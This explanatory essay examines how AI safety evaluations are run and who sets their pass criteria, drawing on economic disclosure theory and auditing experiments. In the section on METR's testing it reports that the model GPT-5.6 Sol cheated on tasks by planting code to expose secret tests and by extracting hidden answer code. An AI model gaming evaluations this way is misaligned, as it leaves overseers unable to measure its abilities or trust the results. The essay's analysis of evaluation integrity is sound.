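# Independence of AI safety evaluations: who sets the pass criteria and whether results can be replicated

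## What a safety evaluation decides and who makes each choice

A safety evaluation is a test or other structured assessment of whether an AI system can or does cause a particular harm, or whether its safeguards work. One evaluation might measure how much a chatbot helps a novice plan a biological attack. Another might place a model in a simulated computer network and count how often it breaks into the other machines. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run such evaluations to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. They then summarise the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model.

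Some of the testing falls to third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its evidence. The main ones are these:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how much work AI agents can do unaided, including work that could speed up AI research itself.
- Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' control.
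- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds tools for studying how models behave.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology and whether the safeguards against misuse work.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests leading models on behalf of the British government.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart. OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), listed both institutes among its partners.

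### From the choice of danger to the published report

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, says an assessment typically has two stages, both carried out by the developer's own staff. They first ask whether the model crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. If it does, they ask whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Developers choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply. The two stages involve about eight separate choices, most of which can be seen in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026.

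Someone has to choose which dangers an evaluation covers. OpenAI assessed Sol under its safety framework, a published policy on thresholds, tests and safeguards. The assessment covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and "AI self-improvement", the automation of AI research. OpenAI sets no threshold for dangers outside the framework, so it reaches no verdict on them. Government evaluators decide for themselves what to test. AISI chose chemical and biological misuse, cyber attack, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards, mainly based on where the harm could be greatest. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* treats the freedom to choose which risks to test as part of what makes an outside evaluator's results legitimate.

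The next step is testing. AISI uses automatically graded question sets, tasks for AI agents (such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer), probing by human experts, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. The quicker tests take days and cover a wide range, while the slower ones take weeks but come closer to answering the question the evaluation was set up to answer. AISI warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone. The developer's team picks the tests for its own assessment, and an outside evaluator usually brings its own.

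Elicitation is the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through better prompts, extra training, tools or more computing time. If testers make too little effort, a model can score low on a dangerous ability and look safe. AISI conceded that it was still far from being able to claim that its tests bring out as much ability as a motivated attacker would. Evaluators decide how much effort to make within the time the developer gives them. NPR reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, before release, but SecureBio ended up with four. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, states in its voluntary standard AEF-1 that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

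The pass criterion is the rule that turns results into a verdict such as "safe enough to release". Developers generally write their own. OpenAI, for example, grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Whoever applies this criterion must use considerable judgement to decide which attacks are "novel" and which targets are "hardened". AISI wants to define in advance which test results count as crossing each threshold, but it described this as a long-term goal.

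Whoever ran the test normally scores it next, using human experts or a second AI model that grades answers against a written rubric. Someone then has to decide what the scores mean. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. The estimated rate of disallowed sexual content was 0.07%, against 0.05% for the previous model, a relative rise of 40% that was statistically significant by the company's test. OpenAI judged that the absolute rate was still low and that the model "meets our safety bar in this area". Many readers would agree, but OpenAI set the bar, ran the test and decided that the rise was acceptable.

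After the evaluation, the developer decides whether to release the model. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity but released the model in September 2026 with stronger protections. Crossing a threshold can therefore lead a developer to add safeguards rather than withhold a model. A good result from an evaluator isn't approval to release a model either, as AISI considers the science too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe.

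Finally, the developer writes the system card and chooses how much detail to include. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which developers would disclose what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result fed into their decisions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators disclose enough for another evaluator to replicate their work where feasible. Current practice falls short of these recommendations. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now."

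An outside evaluator that runs its own tests chooses the tests, decides within limits how to elicit the model's capabilities, and scores the results. The developer still sets the pass threshold and decides whether to release the model.

### How one scoring rule changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring sounds like the clerical part of all this. METR's measurement of Sol in June 2026 is a good reason to think otherwise.

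METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model a large set of software tasks that humans have also completed, and rates each task by how long the humans took. Models succeed less often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

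METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions during a test). METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score such runs.

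| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Every row uses the same model and the same runs. The estimate varies by a factor of more than 20 because the long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses one half, and METR had no data left on several of the most informative long tasks once it set the cheating runs aside. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, which shows how little the remaining data constrain the estimate. The ranking also depends on the rule. At 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6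 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

As a hypothetical example, if a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours (one working week), Sol would not need them under the first rule but would under the other two. A reader who saw only the verdict would not know that it depended on a line in the scoring instructions.

There is a decent case for METR's standard rule, which counts a stolen answer as a failure. A model that steals the answer has not done the task, and METR had the rule before it tested Sol, so it can't have chosen the rule to suit the result. But a stolen answer doesn't show that the model was unable to do the work honestly, and breaking into a hidden test suite takes some skill. In a test of dangerous ability, each run marked as a failure also makes the model look less capable and therefore safer, so a cautious regulator and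 a cautious benchmark designer could reasonably choose opposite rules.

METR published all three figures but declined to treat any of them as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI made a stronger claim in the system card, that Sol did not reach even the High threshold, and METR's conclusion about Critical does not settle that.

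METR has since changed its task suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update in November 2026, and the rest of its title describes those capabilities as harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should help with the shortage of data at the top of the scale, but they don't remove the need for a rule about cheating.

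### Four kinds of independence

Independence can mean at least four different things, and an evaluator can have some without the others. People call METR's test of Sol independent, and in some respects it was. The distinctions below roughly follow the AEF-1 standard, as SecureBio describes it.

An evaluator is financially independent when its income does not depend on pleasing the developer. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and states that no payment depends on the results. SecureBio accepts funding for some engagements, refuses it for others and discloses which. Refusing fees doesn't entirely remove the pressure to please the developer. METR receives free computing time and access to unreleased models, and acknowledged in a disclosure that NPR quotes that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies."

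Independence in method means that the evaluator chooses the tests and controls the analysis. SecureBio insists on both. An outside firm that builds a specialised test to fill a gap in a developer's own programme may do excellent work, but it is adding to the developer's capacity. The Frontier Model Forum itself distinguishes such work from checking the developer's claims.

Independence in access to evidence means that the evaluator can see what it needs, even if the developer would not have volunteered it. For the Sol test, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual restraints, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and answers to a questionnaire. That is a lot by the field's standards, but it was not enough to establish whether training was teaching models to behave or only to evade monitoring. METR said no ordinary pre-release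 test could answer that question, because it requires deep access to a company's internal systems. One response is to use embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's first embedded evaluators in November 2026.

Independence in publication means the evaluator can report what it found. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR's informal understanding was that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight on the public's behalf.

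Access and publication seem to conflict, because the more confidential material an evaluator sees, the more of its argument the developer can ask it to remove. The clearest case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw a range of sensitive internal data and could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving rivals a roadmap. He also accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

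### Reanalysis, rerun and independent replication

Checking can itself mean several things, and writers on AI often use "replication" for all of them.

In a reanalysis, a new analyst draws conclusions from the original data. METR's work at Anthropic was mostly reanalysis. METR examined the company's internal records, interviewed some of its staff, and concluded for itself that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A reanalysis can expose a bad inference, but it can do little about wrong or selective data.

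In a rerun, an outsider repeats the same test on the same model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "replication testing". In its example, a developer reports that its model falls just short of a threshold for autonomous AI research, and an outsider might run those tests again with identical prompts and scoring. Reruns catch coding errors, chance results and scores that drop sharply when someone rewords a prompt. They also repeat every flaw in the test's design. If an outsider had rerun METR's test of Sol under METR's standard rule, it might well have obtained close to 11.3 hours again, but that would not have shown whether cheating should count as failure.

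In an independent replication, an outsider tests the same claim using their own data and usually their own methods. OpenAI had classed Sol as High in biological and chemical risk. SecureBio ran its own biology tests on a version close to the one OpenAI planned to launch, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records higher scores than any earlier model on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. These results fit OpenAI's classification and are better evidence than a rerun of OpenAI's tests would have been, because a mistake in those tests would not carry over into SecureBio's. However, the two sets of results are not on the same scale, so SecureBio's scores support the claim that Sol is unusually capable in biology but can't show on their own that it meets OpenAI's threshold for High.

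## Why a result means less when the tested party sets the criterion

A pass on a safety evaluation is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have failed. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the chance that a safe model passes by the chance that an unsafe one does. A developer that controls the test can lower this ratio in several ways, some of which involve no false statement. The pass rates below are invented for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones.

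### Choosing the test after seeing the results

Suppose a safe model passes any one test 90% of the time and an unsafe model passes 20% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 4.5. Suppose also that a reader starts with even odds (1 to 1) that the model is safe. After a pass, the reader uses Bayes's rule to multiply those odds by the ratio and gets 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 82% that the model is safe.

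Suppose the developer runs five independent tests of this kind and reports only the best result. An unsafe model fails any one test 80% of the time, so it fails all five about 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power) and passes at least one 67% of the time. A safe model almost always passes at least one. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and a reader who knows how the developer chose the result should be only about 60% confident that the model is safe, while a reader who thinks there was a single test will still be 82% confident.

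| Tests run, best one reported | Chance that an unsafe model passes at least one | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.8 | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 | 53% |

The five results together would have been excellent evidence. A safe model usually passes four or five of the tests, and an unsafe one usually passes one or none. Exactly one pass in five is about 900 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, so the same pass, reported with the four failures, would be close to proof that the model is unsafe.

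These figures probably overstate the effect, because they assume the tests are independent. Real tests of one model tend to share prompts and tools and to miss the same problems. If all five tests always had the same result, reporting only the best one would make no difference.

A developer can also get several chances to pass from a single test if the test has several defensible scoring rules. METR's test of Sol had three, and a developer that chose among them after seeing the runs could have picked the result. Developers can also give a model extra chances without being dishonest. If a model fails a test, the developer's staff may look hard for bugs, find a real one, fix it and run the test again. If they don't look as hard after a pass, they are unintentionally reporting the best of several attempts.

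In preregistration, the developer publicly records its pass criterion and planned analysis before collecting any data, so it can't choose them after seeing the results. Medical researchers use it to guard against outcome switching, which is changing a trial's main measure after seeing the results.

### Designing the test in advance and reporting honestly

Preregistration still lets the developer choose which test to register. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how much such a choice can help the person making it. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

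An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Convicting is still a reasonable response each time the evidence points to guilt.

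The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants the public to accept its AI systems. Suppose 630 of 900 systems (70%) are safe, and the public accepts a system only if at least 90% confident that it is safe.

1. With no test, the public is 70% confident in each system, so it rejects all 900.
2. With a perfect test, it accepts the 630 safe systems and rejects the other 270.
3. The developer wants as many acceptances as possible, so its best test passes every safe system. Failing a safe one would lose an acceptance and also make each remaining pass less convincing.
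4. The test can then let some unsafe systems through, as long as the 630 safe ones still make up 90% of all passes. Since 630 is 90% of 700, there is room for 70 unsafe systems.
5. Those 70 are about 26% of the 270 unsafe systems. The public accepts 700 systems, and a tenth of them are unsafe.

If *q* is the share of unsafe systems that pass, the developer needs 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*q*) to be at least 0.9, so *q* can be at most 7/27, or about 0.26.

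A system that fails this test is certainly unsafe. After a pass, the public is exactly 90% confident that the system is safe, and at that level it is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is typical of the test that works best for its designer, because if a pass left the audience more confident, the designer could let a few more bad cases through.

The public therefore gains nothing from the test. If people will accept a system only when it is at least 90% likely to be safe, they must consider accepting an unsafe system nine times as bad as accepting a safe one is good. The harm from the 70 unsafe systems then exactly cancels the benefit of the 630 safe ones, and the public would have done as well by rejecting everything. The judge also gains nothing, because she is right 70% of the time with the prosecutor's evidence and would be right just as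 often if she acquitted everyone.

The public's own standard of acceptance protects it here. If the public insisted on 99% confidence that a system was safe, the developer's best test could pass only about 2% of unsafe systems. If the public would accept systems without a test, a developer that cared only about acceptance would have no reason to run an informative one. Developers do run informative tests, so they presumably have other motives, such as wanting to know what they have built.

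In practice, no developer can tune a test so that exactly 26% of unsafe systems pass, and a developer may not know what level of confidence the public wants. The model also assumes that the sender (here, the developer) can't hide or distort a result once it exists. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that this assumption is strong but think it fits many real cases. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the sender may withhold results, provided that the audience knows what the sender chose to find out and can verify whatever the sender reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the sender gains at least as much in this model as in any other form of communication with a rational audience. So 26% is best read as an upper limit on the share of unsafe systems that a developer can get past people who reason correctly about its motives, though people who don't may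 accept more.

One of the paper's clearest real cases is the registered drug trial, in which researchers must record the design before they enrol anyone. This case shows a problem with relying on preregistration alone. Preregistration stops a developer from choosing among results, but it also makes the developer's commitment to its chosen test believable, which the prosecutor's strategy depends on. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the related example of a drug company choosing which animal tests to begin with. An AI developer could register a test with modest elicitation, run it exactly as promised and publish every score. Safe models would pass, but so would a fair number of dangerous ones whose abilities the test didn't bring out.

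The strategy depends on the sender controlling all the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that an unexpected witness could upset the prosecutor's plan, since he would have to report that testimony too. An independent replication could upset a developer's plan in a similar way, because it produces evidence that the developer didn't design.

Economists built these models for courts, sales and finance, and they still apply only loosely to AI. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that AI evaluations may differ from other kinds of testing in important ways, and calls for more game-theoretic work on them.

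### Why readers can't simply treat silence as bad news

Economists' standard reply to worries about selective reporting is that a sensible audience will assume the worst about anything it isn't shown. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can withhold data about a product but can't misreport it. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument.

Suppose five developers each know their own model's safety score, and the scores are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If all five stay silent, readers assume each model scores the average, 50, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. The average of the remaining four is 40, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The average of the last three is then 30, so the developer with 50 publishes. This continues until only the developer with 10 is silent, and readers can infer its score. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest*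 (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

Milgrom proves the result more directly. The salesman never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. A rational buyer's opinions must also be correct on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either, and the salesman might as well disclose everything.

He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the best results, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This buyer is like the reader who knows that the developer ran five tests and published the best. That reader can correct the estimate from 82% to 60% by being sceptical, but can't learn what the other four results would have shown.

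The argument works only if the reader can tell when the developer is withholding something. Milgrom makes this assumption explicit when he says that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested, but did not develop, a version in which the buyer doesn't know how much data there is. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained that company managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts because investors can't be sure the managers have any. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the general point that unraveling stops working when the audience is unsure what the sender knows.

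If 50 of 100 developers have safe models, and half of the safe group and half of the unsafe group have run a decisive test, 25 developers have good results and publish them. The other 75 are silent: 25 have bad results and 50 never ran the test. Of those 50, 25 have safe models, so a reader should put the chance that a silent developer's model is safe at 25 in 75, or about 33%. That is lower than the initial 50%, but publishing a bad result would reduce it to 0%, so a developer with a bad result stays silent. If 90% of each group had run the test, the chance that a silent developer's model is safe would be only about 9%, and silence would help a developer with a bad result much less.

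Readers of AI system cards often can't tell whether a developer got a bad result and left it out or never ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues warn about reports that give results only for models with safeguards applied, which can look much less dangerous than the same models after someone has bypassed the safeguards. A reader of such a report doesn't know whether the developer also tested the unprotected model.

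Developers can also have good reasons for leaving things out, which makes omissions even harder to interpret. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers may omit examples because these could reveal something useful to an attacker. If readers accept that explanation, a developer with something to hide can give it too.

Punishing concealment can make it more common. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) analyses a seller who must pay damages to buyers if they later discover that he withheld an estimate of an asset's value. When the damages rise, or the seller is more likely to get caught, he discloses less often. A plausible reason is that buyers will pay more to a silent seller if they expect compensation later. A fine paid to the government wouldn't have that effect, so the result may not carry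 over to AI regulation. A more direct approach is to remove the uncertainty about what evidence exists. Even a list of every test that a developer ran, with no scores, would let readers see which results are missing.

### When a test becomes a target

When an outsider sets the pass criterion, the developer can no longer choose the test but can still aim its work at passing it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *Goodhart's law* (2018), which appears on an anonymous blog and reads as his own account of the remark, explains that central banks had begun to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most reliably. In many countries the relationship broke down, most severely for the measures they had chosen. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele,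 1999) stresses that such regularities can be real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to track. One of his examples was a programme in Texarkana that paid teaching contractors for improvements in their pupils' test scores. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. They didn't control whether they got paid, and an outside evaluator caught them, but the scores were still worthless as evidence of learning.

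A developer could also weaken an outsider's test by training its models on similar questions. Suppose the outsider chooses the single test from the first example and fixes the criterion in advance. If the training makes unsafe models pass 60% of the time instead of 20%, the likelihood ratio drops from 4.5 to 1.5, which is as bad as letting the developer choose the best of five.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four ways in which this kind of collapse happens, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

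- In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are only imperfectly related. A basketball team that picks players purely by height will get tall players, but not the best ones.
- In extremal Goodhart, people push the measure so far that the old relationship no longer applies. A test that worked on weak models may fail on much stronger ones, with little warning.
- In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. Training a model to refuse the exact wording of a test's questions would raise its safety score and might do nothing else.
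- In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the measure. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes, the classification divides this type further according to how the regulator and the regulated party behave.

Goodhart's law does not always hold, however. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough (a "long tail"), the highest scores mostly come from cases in which the measure is badly wrong, and pushing for higher scores can damage the goal. In milder cases, extra effort on the measure is merely wasted. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a more general account that includes benign cases. A good safety test may therefore remain useful after some training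 towards it, but it is hard to know in advance which tests will.

Outsiders who set criteria also have interests. *Goodhart's law* observes that authorities that set a target often want to show they have met it, and may overlook manipulation to claim success. A regulator that has announced a safety standard might be reluctant to find that most models pass it for bad reasons. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term "safetywashing" for the developers' side of this problem, in which they meet formal metrics that do little for actual safety. It recommends tying disclosure duties to real safety outcomes, which someone would still have to measure.

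### What the developer knows

The strongest argument for letting developers set their own criteria is that they know their systems best. Benchmark scores depend heavily on elicitation, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out. People who have worked with a model for months should know better which settings bring out its abilities and which failures to look for.

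This advantage can outweigh some self-serving selection. Suppose an outsider's less informed test passes 80% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. Its likelihood ratio is 2, so a pass raises a reader's probability that the model is safe from 50% to about 67%. The developer's better test from the first example is just as informative if the developer secretly reports the best of three attempts, more informative if it reports the best of two, and less informative if it reports the best of five. Whether the advantage outweighs the selection therefore depends on how large the advantage is and how freely the developer selects, and these are hard to estimate from outside.

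There is also a case against rigid criteria. The same paper accepts that developers may prefer, "for justifiable reasons", to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of binding themselves to a threshold. METR's verdict on Sol supports this, since a rule tied to the time horizon would have forced METR to rely on a figure it didn't trust.

But a developer can contribute its knowledge without setting the pass criterion. Its staff can tell an outside evaluator which settings make the model most capable, and the evaluator can decide what score counts as a pass. This works only if the staff share what they know even when it makes their model look worse, and the evaluator can't easily tell when they have held something back.

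## Experiments on who hires and pays the evaluator

The theory explains why a good result should be weaker evidence when the tested party controls the evaluation, but only data can show how much weaker. Some researchers have measured this by randomly assigning who hires an evaluator, or who readers think paid for a study. The best-known experiments of this kind concern factory pollution, criminal offenders and drug trials.

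### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has relied on private auditors to check its dirtier factories since 1996. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the plant and to the state regulator. The formal safeguards are that a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its certificate for filing false reports.

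*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes conversations in which the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the information in the audit reports was unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost an estimated 40,000, so auditors were presumably skipping some measurements. An audit firm with a reputation for leniency could also expect more business, because the plants did the hiring.

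The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. The other half got four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
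3. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

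Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made unannounced re-measurements at a sample of plants under the usual system. The auditors' reports and the re-measurements differed most for particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit and 7% above it. The re-measurements found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

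Bunching just below a limit can have innocent causes. Plants might clean up only as much as the law requires, or the regulator might have chosen a limit that most plants could just meet. In either case, the re-measured readings would have bunched in the same place, and they didn't. Nobody could have ruled out these explanations from the auditors' reports alone. Readers of a system card are in a similar position when a developer reports that its model falls just short of a threshold.

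Under the usual system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings across all pollutants were within the limit, but when the readings were re-measured, about 56% were. The reforms closed most of this gap.

| How far auditors' reports exceeded the re-measurements | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readings within the limit | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
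| Share of readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 27.0 percentage points | 8.5 percentage points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system. This makes it unlikely that the fall came only from recruiting more honest auditors.

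About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. But the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, since the regulator seldom threatened them with closure or cut off their power. It did so more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

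The pollution estimate is less secure than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings are genuine because the plants had a record of violations.

### Why nobody knows which change worked

Each plant got either the whole package or none of it, so the comparison measures only the combined effect. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of them would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, they could pick lenient ones even if the money came from a central pool. Re-measurement would be a weak deterrent if leniency still won repeat business, and without re-measurement an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. A common fund for AI evaluators that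 let developers choose among them would copy only one part of the package, and the experiment didn't measure that part's separate effect.

The evidence on the separate parts of the reform is weaker. Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, when the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The timing suggests that the bonus mattered, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the usual system if the colleges had recently re-measured one of their plants, perhaps because they realised that checks were possible there too.

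The researchers estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they describe these figures as far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the re-measurement might have started colluding with the auditors.

### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

Many of the auditors in Gujarat must have known that their reports were false. A more worrying possibility for AI is that a conscientious evaluator becomes biased towards the client without noticing.

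In American courts, the prosecution and the defence often hire their own psychologists to assess how dangerous an offender is, and the prosecution's experts tend to give higher scores. But this doesn't show that being hired by one side changes an expert's scores, because lawyers look for experts who will help them, and experts choose their clients too. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases.

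The psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues removed this selection in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They trained 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists on two standard instruments and paid them to score the same sex offenders' files. A retired lawyer briefed the experts for about 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that only four realised they were being deceived.

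On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), the experts who believed they were working for the prosecution scored all three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence experts did. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert. Ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. Courts usually treat a score of 30 or more as a danger sign, so six points can matter a good deal.

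The gap was smaller on the other instrument, the Static-99, where the prosecution expert's score was higher by more than two standard errors in 18% to 20% of pairs. Palo Alto University attributes this difference to how much judgement the instruments require, since the Static-99 is more structured and the PCL-R relies more on clinical inference. Across the cases and instruments, the average gap in Murrie and colleagues' experiment was up to 0.85 standard deviations.

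The experts earned $100 per file whatever score they gave, although some may have hoped for more work. Murrie told PBS that all of them considered allegiance a problem in their field, but hardly any thought it affected their own judgment.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) told each of 159 mock experts in Germany that they had been hired by the defence, a lawyer supporting the prosecution or the court to assess an allegation of child abuse. The groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility didn't differ significantly, but those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the allegation than those on the prosecution's side. A structured method for comparing hypotheses made no significant difference to either result. More than half of the participants were students,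 and the fee was only a few euros, so this was a weaker test than Murrie's. It still suggests that allegiance can affect which evidence an evaluator emphasises even when the conclusion stays the same.

### How physicians read industry-funded trials

Who pays for a study can also change how much people believe it. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) had 269 physicians each read three abstracts for trials of three invented drugs. The trials' rigour was high, medium or low, depending on features such as blinding and sample size. Each abstract either named no funder or listed the funder as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or a drug company in which the lead author had a financial interest.

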